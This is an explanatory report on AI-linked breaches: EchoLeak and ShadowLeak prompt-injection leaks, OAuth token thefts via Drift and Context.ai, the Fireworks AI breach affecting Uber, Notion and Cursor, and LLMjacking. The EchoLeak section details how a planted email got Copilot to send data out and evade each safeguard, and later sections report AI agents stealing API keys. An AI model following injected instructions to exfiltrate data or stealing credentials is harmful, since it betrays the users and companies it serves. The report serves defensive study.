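An assistant that fetches a claim file only when a handler needs it keeps the file out of the model's weights, but it needs permission to read the files, often without anyone logging in. In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could exploit this kind of access against Microsoft 365 Copilot users by sending an email. The same year, thieves stole access tokens stored by Salesloft, the company behind the Drift chatbot, and used them to copy customer records from other companies, probably hundreds.

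### Standing access and the tokens behind it

Copilot's model learned nothing about a particular company's business in training, so when an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's data for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk with customers and keep track of the conversations. Companies typically connect it to their records in Salesforce, a hosted database for sales and customer service, as The Record reported. Visitors arrive at any hour, so the connection has to work when no employee is present.

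An outside vendor usually gets this access through OAuth, a standard way of delegating permission. Suppose the insurer wants an AI tool to sort the claims mail it keeps in Google Workspace.

1. A claims handler clicks "connect", and the tool sends the handler's browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The handler logs in at Google and approves the list. The tool never sees the password.
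3. Google gives the tool an access token, which it presents with each request for mail, and a refresh token.
4. The access token expires, often after about an hour. The tool then uses the refresh token to get a new one without another login.

Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that Google ties both tokens to the tool's identity and that the tool's vendor stores them on its own servers. Someone who steals a working access token normally doesn't need the handler's password or the code from the handler's phone. A refresh token usually works only with the tool's credentials, but an intruder on the vendor's servers may be able to steal those too. A vendor with hundreds of customers therefore holds access to hundreds of companies, much as an inference provider may hold keys issued by its customers.

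### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker needed no account at the target company and only had to email an employee.

The email could do harm only if Copilot retrieved it, and the attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask. Aim's researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each titled as a guide to a subject such as staff induction or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in every section. They didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

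Copilot then placed text from the email in the same prompt as the company's own documents. The instructions in the email were to take the most sensitive information in the prompt and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. A web server can record every address that a browser requests from it, so the request would deliver the data to the attacker. Copilot presented the address as an image in its answer, and browsers load images automatically. Microsoft had safeguards at several points along this route, but the researchers found a way past each one.

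| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier checks incoming text for prompt injections | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot |
| A filter removes links and images that point to outside sites | The researchers used a less common way of writing them, which the filter didn't recognise |
| The browser loads images only from approved sites | One approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch any other address on request |
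| Copilot names the documents behind an answer | The email asked its recipient never to mention it, for "compliance" reasons |

The researchers called this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The attack could take only what was in the prompt at that moment, such as retrieved documents and the earlier conversation, not every file the employee could open.

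Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email led Copilot to collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The employee still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July. In a blog note, Willison (2025) counted a dozen products with this kind of weakness. He attributes it to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

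### Severity, repair and the search for victims

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Under both ratings, the attack requires no account and no action by the user. These scores measure how much harm a flaw allows, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), an entry for another Copilot flaw that could disclose data, also lists a severity of 9.3, with an estimated 0.5% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

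Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Customers did not have to install anything, but they had also been unable to protect themselves during the roughly four months between the report and the fix. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

Microsoft found no sign that criminals had used the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This is plausible, since Microsoft runs the service and could search its records for unusual requests to the Teams address, but customers can't repeat that check. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak moved prompt injection from a theoretical risk to a practical one. That is fair if they mean it worked on a widely sold product, but nobody is known to have lost data to the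 attack.

A similar attack on ChatGPT, ShadowLeak, would have been even harder for a victim to notice. An email with hidden instructions led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which the user had connected to Gmail, to send data from the inbox to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no known victims.

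### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

Websites once had a similar problem with databases. A visitor could type part of a database command into a form, and the database would run it. Developers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

Language models have no such separation, because instructions and outside text reach them as one sequence of tokens. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting markers around outside text and instructing the model to ignore commands between them. But the markers are part of the same sequence, so they can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't prevent every attack.

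Ordinary documents also contain many instructions. A colleague's email might say "please send the figures by Friday", and an assistant that summarises a mailbox has to recognise that as a request. The EchoLeak email read like such a message. It was dangerous because an outsider had written it and because it concerned the company's private data, and a classifier given only the wording can't detect either of those facts. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real prompt injections to train classifiers on.

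Attackers can also keep trying. If a classifier catches 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. File permissions don't help either, because the employee was allowed to read the documents and Copilot was acting for the employee.

### Drift: one vendor's tokens, hundreds of companies

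The Drift thefts relied on stolen OAuth tokens rather than on misleading a model. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had bought Drift in 2024. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept program code. The intruder later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens, which connected Drift to its customers' other systems, according to a summary of the investigation in Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

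The intruder used the tokens between 8 August and at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the campaign (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder counted the records in a company's Salesforce account, exported large numbers of them, and searched the copies for passwords and for keys to Amazon and Snowflake, a hosted data service. The researchers concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials for further break-ins.

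Cloudflare was one of the companies affected. The table combines Google's dates with those in Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August | The intruder tries out a Cloudflare token and, separately, reads mail in a few companies' Google accounts through Drift Email |
| 12 August | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
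| 17 August | The intruder finishes copying Cloudflare's data |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google warns that the theft also affects Drift's connections to other services |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but the site reported that only 22 companies had confirmed an impact by early September. The true number probably lies between the two, since the higher figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing and many victims had no reason to announce that they were affected. Cloudflare also put the number of affected organisations in the hundreds.

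Cloudflare heard about the theft six days after the intruder finished. The stolen data included 104 Cloudflare API tokens, all of which the company replaced after finding no suspicious use of them, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*. Elastic, a search software company, received no notice. It investigated after the public announcements and found that the intruder might have had access to one mailbox through Drift Email. Some messages in it contained credentials that might still have worked, so Elastic warned the customers concerned. Drift customers who waited to hear from Salesloft could therefore have missed an exposure.

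Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services. Customers who had connected Drift with ordinary API keys had to cancel those themselves.

### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

The companies in the Drift case had chosen Drift as a supplier. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had no contract with the AI company Context.ai, but one employee connected the two companies by signing up.

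In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents could work in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace. Context.ai has an interest in saying so, but Vercel's own account doesn't contradict it.

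An intruder broke into Context.ai's cloud environment in March 2026 and probably took users' tokens. Vercel (2026) describes how the intruder used a Vercel employee's token to take over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. Those systems held customers' environment variables, which are the settings an application needs to run and often include passwords and API keys for other services. The intruder could read the variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel first reported that the breach affected a limited subset of customers and later found a small number of additional affected accounts.

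Context.ai had noticed the break-in in March but informed only one customer. It did not learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken tokens. Trend Micro notes one customer's claim that OpenAI had warned on 10 April of a leaked key, nine days before Vercel's announcement, but there is no second source. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, Vercel's chief executive suspected that AI had helped the intruder because they worked quickly and knew Vercel's systems well, though a skilled person could have done the same without AI.

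### A misread email compared with a stolen token

EchoLeak worked only because a language model was reading the email. The thefts through Drift and Context.ai would have worked as well against a calendar application that stored the same tokens. AI matters in those two cases mainly because it gives companies a reason to grant more access to more vendors, some of them young and small.

Stolen tokens also give an attacker more data for less effort. An EchoLeak email had to get through to each target and could extract only what was in Copilot's prompt, whereas one query in Google's report could retrieve up to 10,000 Salesforce support cases at once. Cancelling a stolen token permanently ends its use, however. Microsoft's repair closed the routes that Aim had found, but a model that reads outside email can still treat some of it as instructions.

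Token theft has confirmed victims, while EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have no confirmed victims, so a company with limited time should secure its tokens first. Prompt injection may be a greater risk than this comparison suggests, though, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary question to an assistant, whereas the Drift intruder left entries in Salesforce's logs.

### What would have limited the damage

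Least privilege, granting only the access a task requires, would have helped in all three cases. The security company Sophos used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce and considered its customers' data much less at risk as a result (Sophos, 2025). Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down its own Drift account in April 2025, four months before the thefts. The insurer's mail-sorting tool likewise needs access only to the claims mailbox, not "Allow All".

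The principle is harder to apply to Copilot. Reddy and Gujral propose that assistants answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only when the employee asks for it. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but claims handlers work with outsiders' letters all day and need to compare them with internal files. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, although they refer to "our tests" in one sentence, so their table of which defences stop which steps rests on reasoning alone.

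Larsen and colleagues recommend limiting how long a Salesforce session can last. This restricts a thief who has only an access token, but the Drift intruder also took refresh tokens, which are designed to obtain new access tokens when old ones expire. Cancelling permissions that nobody has used for a month or two would help more, although it would not affect an assistant that works in the background, because it uses its permission constantly.

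Restricting where a token works looks more promising. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published set of internet addresses. Of the 20 addresses that Google linked to the thefts, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses, the requests sent through Tor would have failed. An intruder who could send requests through Drift's servers would still have got in, but that takes more work and gives Salesloft a chance to notice.

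Administrator approval addresses the Vercel case directly, because employees can't connect a new application to company accounts until someone has reviewed each permission it requests. Approval causes delays, and busy administrators may approve requests without reading them. It would have done little about Drift, which many companies would have accepted as an ordinary sales tool from an established vendor.

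Limits on outgoing links work against prompt injection even when the model follows the injected instructions. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q assistant by no longer turning addresses in answers into links, according to *Trust No AI*. Users lose some convenience, but the defence doesn't depend on recognising a malicious email. EchoLeak bypassed Microsoft's limits because one of the approved sites would contact any other site, so a provider has to check what each approved site can do. An agent such as Deep Research is harder to restrict because it has to visit unfamiliar sites to do its job. Its provider could block it from opening new web addresses once it has read private mail, but the agent could then no longer look up something that a message mentions.

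## The breach of Fireworks AI and its spread to Notion, Uber and Cursor

Fireworks AI runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders broke in twice in October 2026 and took data belonging to several customers, including Uber (ride-hailing), Notion (software for notes and documents) and Cursor (an AI code editor). As in the Drift thefts, one vendor's credentials gave access to other companies' data. The stolen data included AI conversations that customers had shared for usage statistics or training. At Cursor, keys left in old coding sessions let the intruders into more systems and eventually let them send malicious software to Cursor's users.

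### Two breaches in one month

Fireworks detected the first breach on 6 October. Somebody was using the company's internal credentials to read environment variables, the kind of store for passwords and keys that the Vercel intruder had also reached. The variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*.

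The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruder reached those machines the next day and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it detected and stopped the intrusion the same day. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put the loss at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

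| | First breach | Second breach |
|---|---|---|
| Date of detection | 6 October | 24 October |
| Way in | Fireworks' internal credentials | A cloud company hosting development machines |
| Losses | Secrets, account and billing details; for some customers, datasets and incomplete models | Further customer data |
| Intruder, according to Fireworks | A financially motivated criminal group | Not identified |
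| Customer with a known loss | Uber | Notion, according to TechCrunch |

Fireworks believes the group behind the first breach wanted to resell access to AI models. The billing details included addresses, invoices and payment history, but no bank card numbers, according to Inc. Russia.

The loss of what Fireworks called "incomplete models" is hard to assess. The thief may be unable to run them if some of the files were missing, but if they were saved versions from unfinished training, they could work almost as well as the final ones. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* lists model weights among the losses without the word "incomplete", which makes the theft sound more serious than Fireworks' wording does.

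Fireworks' account of the first breach also changed. It originally reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, personal information or inference traffic. On 9 November it said that billing details, datasets and incomplete models had also been accessed, and explained that it had known only about the stolen secrets when it published the bulletin (TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*). That is plausible for 9 October, but by 13 October Uber had confirmed that the intruder had taken drivers' personal information, and Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) was still reporting the original findings on models and training data on 7 November. Uber may not have shared its findings with Fireworks at once, but other customers who relied on the bulletin misjudged the risk for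 about a month.

### Notion: conversations sent away for statistics

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models that answered some users' requests and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use Notion's AI. The thieves took transcripts connected with Insights. According to UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, TechCrunch linked the theft to the attack through the cloud provider. The theft therefore probably happened on 24 October.

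Fireworks told Notion about the unauthorised access on the evening of 2 November, nine days after detecting the second breach. At first, only synthetic test data was known to be affected. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted the files it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the thieves might have taken real customer records, and by 8 November there was a confirmed list. Notion began notifying customers on 9 November, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*. If the theft took place on 24 October, a user who had typed a password into a chat could not have heard about it from Notion for at least 16 days.

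Notion says the theft affected less than 1% of workspaces, while TechCrunch reported about 1% of users. Both figures could be true, because a workspace can have one user or thousands.

Most of the transcripts did not include the author's name or a workspace number. This makes it harder to match a conversation to the person who wrote it, but a request to draft a warning letter to a named employee still identifies that employee. A thief can use an API key without knowing who typed it, and deleting the transcript doesn't cancel the key. The owner has to replace it at the service that issued it.

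In its description of its security practices, Notion says it requires outside providers to meet standards equivalent to its own SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, which involve audits of how a company manages security. Such audits can show that a company controls access to its systems, but they can't rule out a stolen credential or determine whether a customer needed to send the data.

### Uber: the driving licences of almost 150,000 people

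The intruder took images of Uber drivers' licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The combination suggests that Fireworks' models were reading the licences, although Uber described Fireworks only as a vendor with access to some of its data.

Early reports counted 7,870 drivers in three states. ITPro later counted at least 16,236 in several states' figures, and a notice to Oregon's attorney general then gave a total of 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. The rise came from more complete disclosure and does not mean the theft was continuing.

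Accounts differ on where the licences were stored. In a filing with Iowa's attorney general, Uber's lawyers described a cloud storage area that Uber had set up for the vendor's work and its security team oversaw. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reported that the data was in Uber's environment at Fireworks. The filing is more specific and comes directly from Uber. If it is right, Uber controlled the storage and could have decided how long the licences stayed there.

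Uber had alerts on that storage area, but they did not go off because the intruder used valid credentials and Fireworks' usual connections, which made the theft look like the vendor's normal activity.

Uber's investigation dated the theft to 7 October, a day after Fireworks first identified the malicious activity. If both dates are right, the intruder still had access to Uber's data after Fireworks had noticed the break-in, and cutting off that access on 6 October could have prevented the theft of the licences. However, finding every credential an intruder holds can take longer than a day, and cancelling all of a provider's internal credentials at once could interrupt service to its customers.

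Fireworks informed Uber on 9 October, and Uber immediately cut its data connections. Uber's letters to drivers are dated 10 November, four weeks after it confirmed the theft of personal data, according to Hindustan Times' *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers’ personal information in third-party breach*. Uber had found no misuse by then and offered free credit monitoring. This is only mildly reassuring, because a stolen date of birth remains useful for identity fraud for years.

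### Cursor: from one storage key to a malicious update

Cursor published its report on 13 November. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* summarise a chain of five steps.

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key for a storage area that the two companies used to share data. The intruder obtained the key through Fireworks and copied the contents.
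2. The storage area held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their sessions for training. Some of the records contained API keys in readable form.
3. With those keys, the intruder entered several hosted software services that Cursor used internally. They copied archived source code, some support data, and credentials that customers had sent to Cursor's support staff.
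4. The intruder also obtained a credential that could publish extensions, which are add-ons for the editor. Cursor noticed unusual activity, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the intruder already had the publishing credential.
5. On 29 October the intruder used it to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which adds a coding assistant to the editor, in Cursor's extension marketplace. The marketplace distributed them as a normal update.

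Cursor says the session records came from less than 0.05% of users and that the exposed keys affected less than 0.01% of customers. These percentages are a poor measure of the danger, because a single key can open a system that holds many people's data. Oddly, keys from users' sessions opened Cursor's internal tools. The most likely explanation is that some of the sessions belonged to Cursor's own developers, who presumably use the editor too.

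The summaries don't link the key to a particular breach at Fireworks. The first breach is the more likely source, since Fireworks lists secrets among its losses, but the second remains possible.

The altered extension was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, about 11 hours, and reached at most 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. As soon as the editor loaded it, the extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in through SSH, a standard method of remote access, and opened a hidden connection to the attacker's server. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials (Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026)). The names could help an attacker decide which computers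 to search first.

On many Windows and Mac computers the remote login failed, because the code contained errors and the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn SSH on. Probably far fewer than 5,000 backdoors therefore worked. But the code installed itself separately from the extension, so uninstalling the extension could leave the code running. Cursor advised users to clean the computer and replace every credential that had been on it, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). This could take days for a developer with access to many systems.

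The researchers who found the altered extension reported that it was on Open VSX, a public library from which Cursor's marketplace draws extensions. Cursor later said that Open VSX was not compromised and that the intruder had placed the files in the marketplace's cache of local copies. Cursor's account is probably more accurate, because it could inspect its own cache. The attack did not pass through Anthropic's systems, although the malicious update carried the name of its product.

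### How a shared copy becomes a second target

A model has to receive a prompt to answer it, but the Insights transcripts and the Cursor sessions were copies of conversations in which the models had already answered the prompts.

The insurer in the earlier example could easily create such a copy. Suppose it wants a monthly report on what its claims handlers ask the assistant, so it exports their conversations to a vendor that sorts them by topic. The vendor now also holds text from claim files, with different staff and passwords, and may keep it long after the report is finished. If a handler once pasted in the password for the claims database while asking for help with an error, a thief who takes the export can try that password on the database. The insurer's list of suppliers with access to the database would not include the vendor, because the vendor never had permission to use it.

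Such copies are easy to neglect because nobody depends on them. Handlers complain within minutes if the assistant stops working, but nobody notices that last year's export still exists.

An earlier breach at one of OpenAI's suppliers did less harm because the supplier held less sensitive data. Mixpanel, an analytics company, measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. In November 2025 it discovered that an intruder had copied a dataset containing names, email addresses, approximate locations, and details of browsers and operating systems. The dataset contained no passwords or payment details, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. The main danger was that criminals could use the data to write more convincing fraudulent emails. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers.

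As at Fireworks, the published description of who was affected later changed. OpenAI first mentioned only API users. On 19 December, it added a clarification to *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), saying that the incident also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI said it had notified all of them at the same time as the API users.

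OpenAI and Notion had both hired an outside company to help produce usage statistics. OpenAI sent records of website visits, and Notion sent conversations. Visit counts don't show what people use an AI assistant for, but Notion could probably have produced its statistics with much less text.

### Sending less and deleting sooner

Notion could have had the model that answered each request add a topic label, such as "translation" or "meeting notes", and kept only the label for Insights. That model has to read the prompt anyway, so the statistics would not have required another copy. Each answer would have used a few extra tokens, and Notion couldn't have sorted old conversations into new categories later.

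Another option is to take a random sample. If a company has 100,000 conversations a month, a sample of 1,000 will usually estimate the share of each topic to within about three percentage points, while exposing only 1% of the conversations. This works poorly for a firm with 200 conversations, because a useful sample would include most of them.

Neither method would have helped Cursor much, because training a coding model requires the text of the sessions. Cursor could instead have removed the secrets first, using the kind of search that Cloudflare ran on its support cases after the Drift thefts. Many API keys are easy to find because they begin with a recognisable prefix, but a password may look like any other word. Even a good filter is not enough by itself, because an intruder may need only one working key, and a filter that catches 99% of 1,000 keys misses ten.

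Deletion dates would have protected more of Cursor's data. Any session from 2025 was at least nine months old when the breaches occurred, so deleting sessions after 90 days would have removed most of the records. A 90-day expiry on keys would have been a second safeguard, because any key from 2025 would have stopped working by October 2026. Developers sometimes need old data to repeat or check a training run, but Cursor could keep it on its own systems and give a vendor access only during the run.

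Uber could also have limited its loss by setting a deletion date for each licence, even though the vendor may have needed them all. If the vendor read 500 licences a day (an invented figure) and Uber deleted each one from the shared storage after a day, a thief who copied everything would get about 500 licences instead of almost 150,000. The real reduction depends on how long the licences had been there. Uber may have to keep them for legal reasons, but not necessarily where a vendor can read them.

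### Limiting keys and disconnecting in time

Cursor's storage key opened a read-only storage area, so the intruder could copy the files but not alter them. As with Drift's tokens, accepting the key only from the vendor's internet addresses would have stopped an intruder who used it from elsewhere. This restriction takes little effort when the vendor has fixed addresses, but it can interrupt work if the vendor moves to new machines without warning.

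The same rule would probably not have protected Uber's data, because the intruder used connections that ran through Fireworks' own systems. It also would not have stopped a program running on Fireworks' development machines from reading files already stored there. An alert based on volume might have worked better for Uber. If the vendor normally fetched a few hundred licences a day, a request for many thousands should have stood out, even with valid credentials. But if the vendor regularly processed large batches, the theft could still have looked normal.

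All three customers disconnected quickly once they knew they were affected, but too late to prevent the theft. Uber cut its connections on 9 October, two days after the attack. Notion disconnected within a day of hearing from Fireworks, ten days after the second breach. Cursor cancelled the Fireworks key, but this could not recover the publishing credential.

Acting on the first public warning would have been more effective. Fireworks published its bulletin 15 days before the second breach, so a customer who removed its files then could have avoided the later theft. But the bulletin gave customers little reason to remove files, because Fireworks had found no evidence of access to datasets. A provider that is still investigating should therefore tell customers what it has not yet ruled out. Providers are reluctant to do this because some customers would leave unnecessarily.

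Leaving a provider is easier when the models are open-weight, because other providers can run the same ones. Cursor moved its inference traffic away from Fireworks. Notion stopped using open-weight models through Fireworks and suspended Insights. A company that had fine-tuned a model at one provider and kept no copy of the weights would find switching much harder.

The final step of the Cursor attack needs a separate safeguard. In 2025 Wiz found that the publishers of more than 100 extensions for Visual Studio Code, the editor on which Cursor is based, had leaked publishing tokens. The Hacker News' *Over 100 VS Code Extensions Exposed Developers to Hidden Supply Chain Risks* (2025) reports that an attacker could have used the tokens to send malicious updates to 150,000 installations. A digital signature would make a stolen publishing credential less useful. Anthropic would sign each version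 of its extension with a private key, and the editor would refuse to install any copy that didn't match the signature, even if an intruder had put it in the marketplace.

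## The trade in stolen access to hosted models

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run a hosted language model, or reselling that access, so that the victim pays. It appears to have been the aim of the first Fireworks breach. In October and early November 2026, at least 14 platforms where developers build and host AI applications reported security incidents, and in several cases the intruders were looking for customers' access keys.

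### From a stolen key to a cheap subscription

A thief may find a key in public code on GitHub, in a company's cloud account or on a breached hosting platform. The thief then checks that it works. Some thieves ask a model for a one-token answer, which is too little to trigger an alert about unusual usage, according to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million*. The thief can use a working key or pass it to a reseller.

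The reseller runs a proxy, a server that forwards other people's requests. When a subscriber sends a prompt, the proxy adds a stolen key, sends the prompt to the model's provider and returns the answer. The provider records the request as ordinary usage by the key's owner, who gets the bill.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with its incident-response firm Mandiant, calls resellers of stolen model access "LLM Mixers". One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief who supplied Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one organisation with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Jet Night would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much, so the victim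 probably lost far more than the criminals made.

Earlier resellers were more careful. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a proxy from early 2025 that spread its traffic over many accounts, including 55 DeepSeek keys, to keep each owner's bill too small to notice. Running up a huge bill in hours makes more sense if the reseller expects the owner to cancel the key soon. Both methods may still be in use, but a huge bill is much more likely to be noticed, so the published cases probably overstate the typical loss and understate the number of victims.

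Sysdig, a cloud security company, first reported LLMjacking in May 2024. Thieves had stolen cloud credentials and checked which language models each account could use. By early 2026 the practice had become a commercial trade (Morin, 2026, *LLMjacking*). Pillar Security's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar connected the campaign to a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price (Techzine, *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*). Attacks on decoys indicate how actively criminals were searching, but not how many companies they robbed.

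Demand seems to have grown since then. Average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, according to Google research cited in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026).

### The wave of October and November 2026

In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, written for Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine affected platforms by 30 October. Later additions brought the total to 14 and then 15. Some of these companies had released few details, so the count measures reported incidents, not confirmed thefts of AI keys.

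Read and McCarthy also traced two companies' Amazon Bedrock keys to a breach at one of the platforms. The table combines their account with Infobae's summary of the second case.

| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Within 30 minutes of the theft | Within 30 minutes of the theft |
| Traffic while the thief waited | 14 to 120 calls a day | 14 to 120 calls a day |
| Start of heavy use | After 4 days | After 7 days |
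| Heavy use | About 800,000 calls in 30 hours | About 1.7 million calls in 13 hours |
| Successful calls | About 90% | More than 1 million |

The first test was a single request from a home internet address, part of a one-minute sweep through several organisations' keys. It failed with Claude Fable 5.1, then succeeded with Opus 5.5. During the quiet period, the calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, which suggests one program was checking that both still worked. Key B later appeared in what looked like a reseller's pool.

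A program checked how much key A's account was allowed to use, and the heavy traffic began 22 seconds later. Amazon limits the rate of requests in each region, but key A's settings allowed worldwide routing. The thief could therefore spread the requests across regions, so only about 6% of them hit a limit.

At list prices, usage on the two keys came to more than $100,000, or roughly six cents per successful call. Calls in the Jet Night case cost about $2 each. The difference presumably reflects the models used and the length of the prompts and answers, so the number of calls is not a reliable measure of the loss.

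Greig reports that Mandiant saw charges above $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total, at some organisations. Companies call in Mandiant for serious incidents, so these bills are not typical. After the October breach of OpenCode, a coding tool, users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

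Wiz found no flaw common to the breached platforms and no proof that one group was responsible. Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, Warp suspected a supplier, and OpenCode pointed to an old system. However, Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported what looked like a swarm of AI agents, which is some evidence of a connection.

Amazon also found that from 3 October onwards, agents stole AI keys and used them to pay for the models that ran further thefts (Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*). The agents used Artex, an open-source security testing tool, and Wiz told the hosting company Railway that its attackers had used something similar. The similarity is weak evidence of a single group, because anyone can download Artex. Amazon attributes the activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China. Its findings rely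 partly on the agents' records, which may list targets they failed to enter.

### Why platforms and gateways hold so many keys

The insurer's claims assistant needs an access key every time it calls a model. If the assistant runs on a hosting platform, the insurer stores the key there as an environment variable. The platform can encrypt the stored key, but it has to decrypt it to start the application. An intruder who reaches the system that decrypts the key can decrypt other customers' keys too.

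On 20 October an intruder exploited an unknown flaw in the system Railway uses to build customers' applications and stole a credential meant only for that work. The credential also worked on an internal workflow system, which eventually gave the intruder a copy of Railway's source code. Railway noticed the intrusion after six and a half hours, replaced the credential and believed it had contained the attack (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). But the intruder used the source code to find another route, this time to a machine that could decrypt customers' variables.

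Railway expelled the intruder about 26 hours after the first exploit. By then the intruder had decrypted variables from up to 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. Database logs contained searches for variable names matching AI providers' keys, and Railway estimated the unauthorised usage at $740,000, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

An AI gateway is a program that sits between a company's applications and several model providers, and translates each request into the form that the chosen provider expects. It lets the company change models easily, set limits for each team and keep the providers' keys in one place instead of in each application. But anyone who breaks into the gateway may get the keys for every provider.

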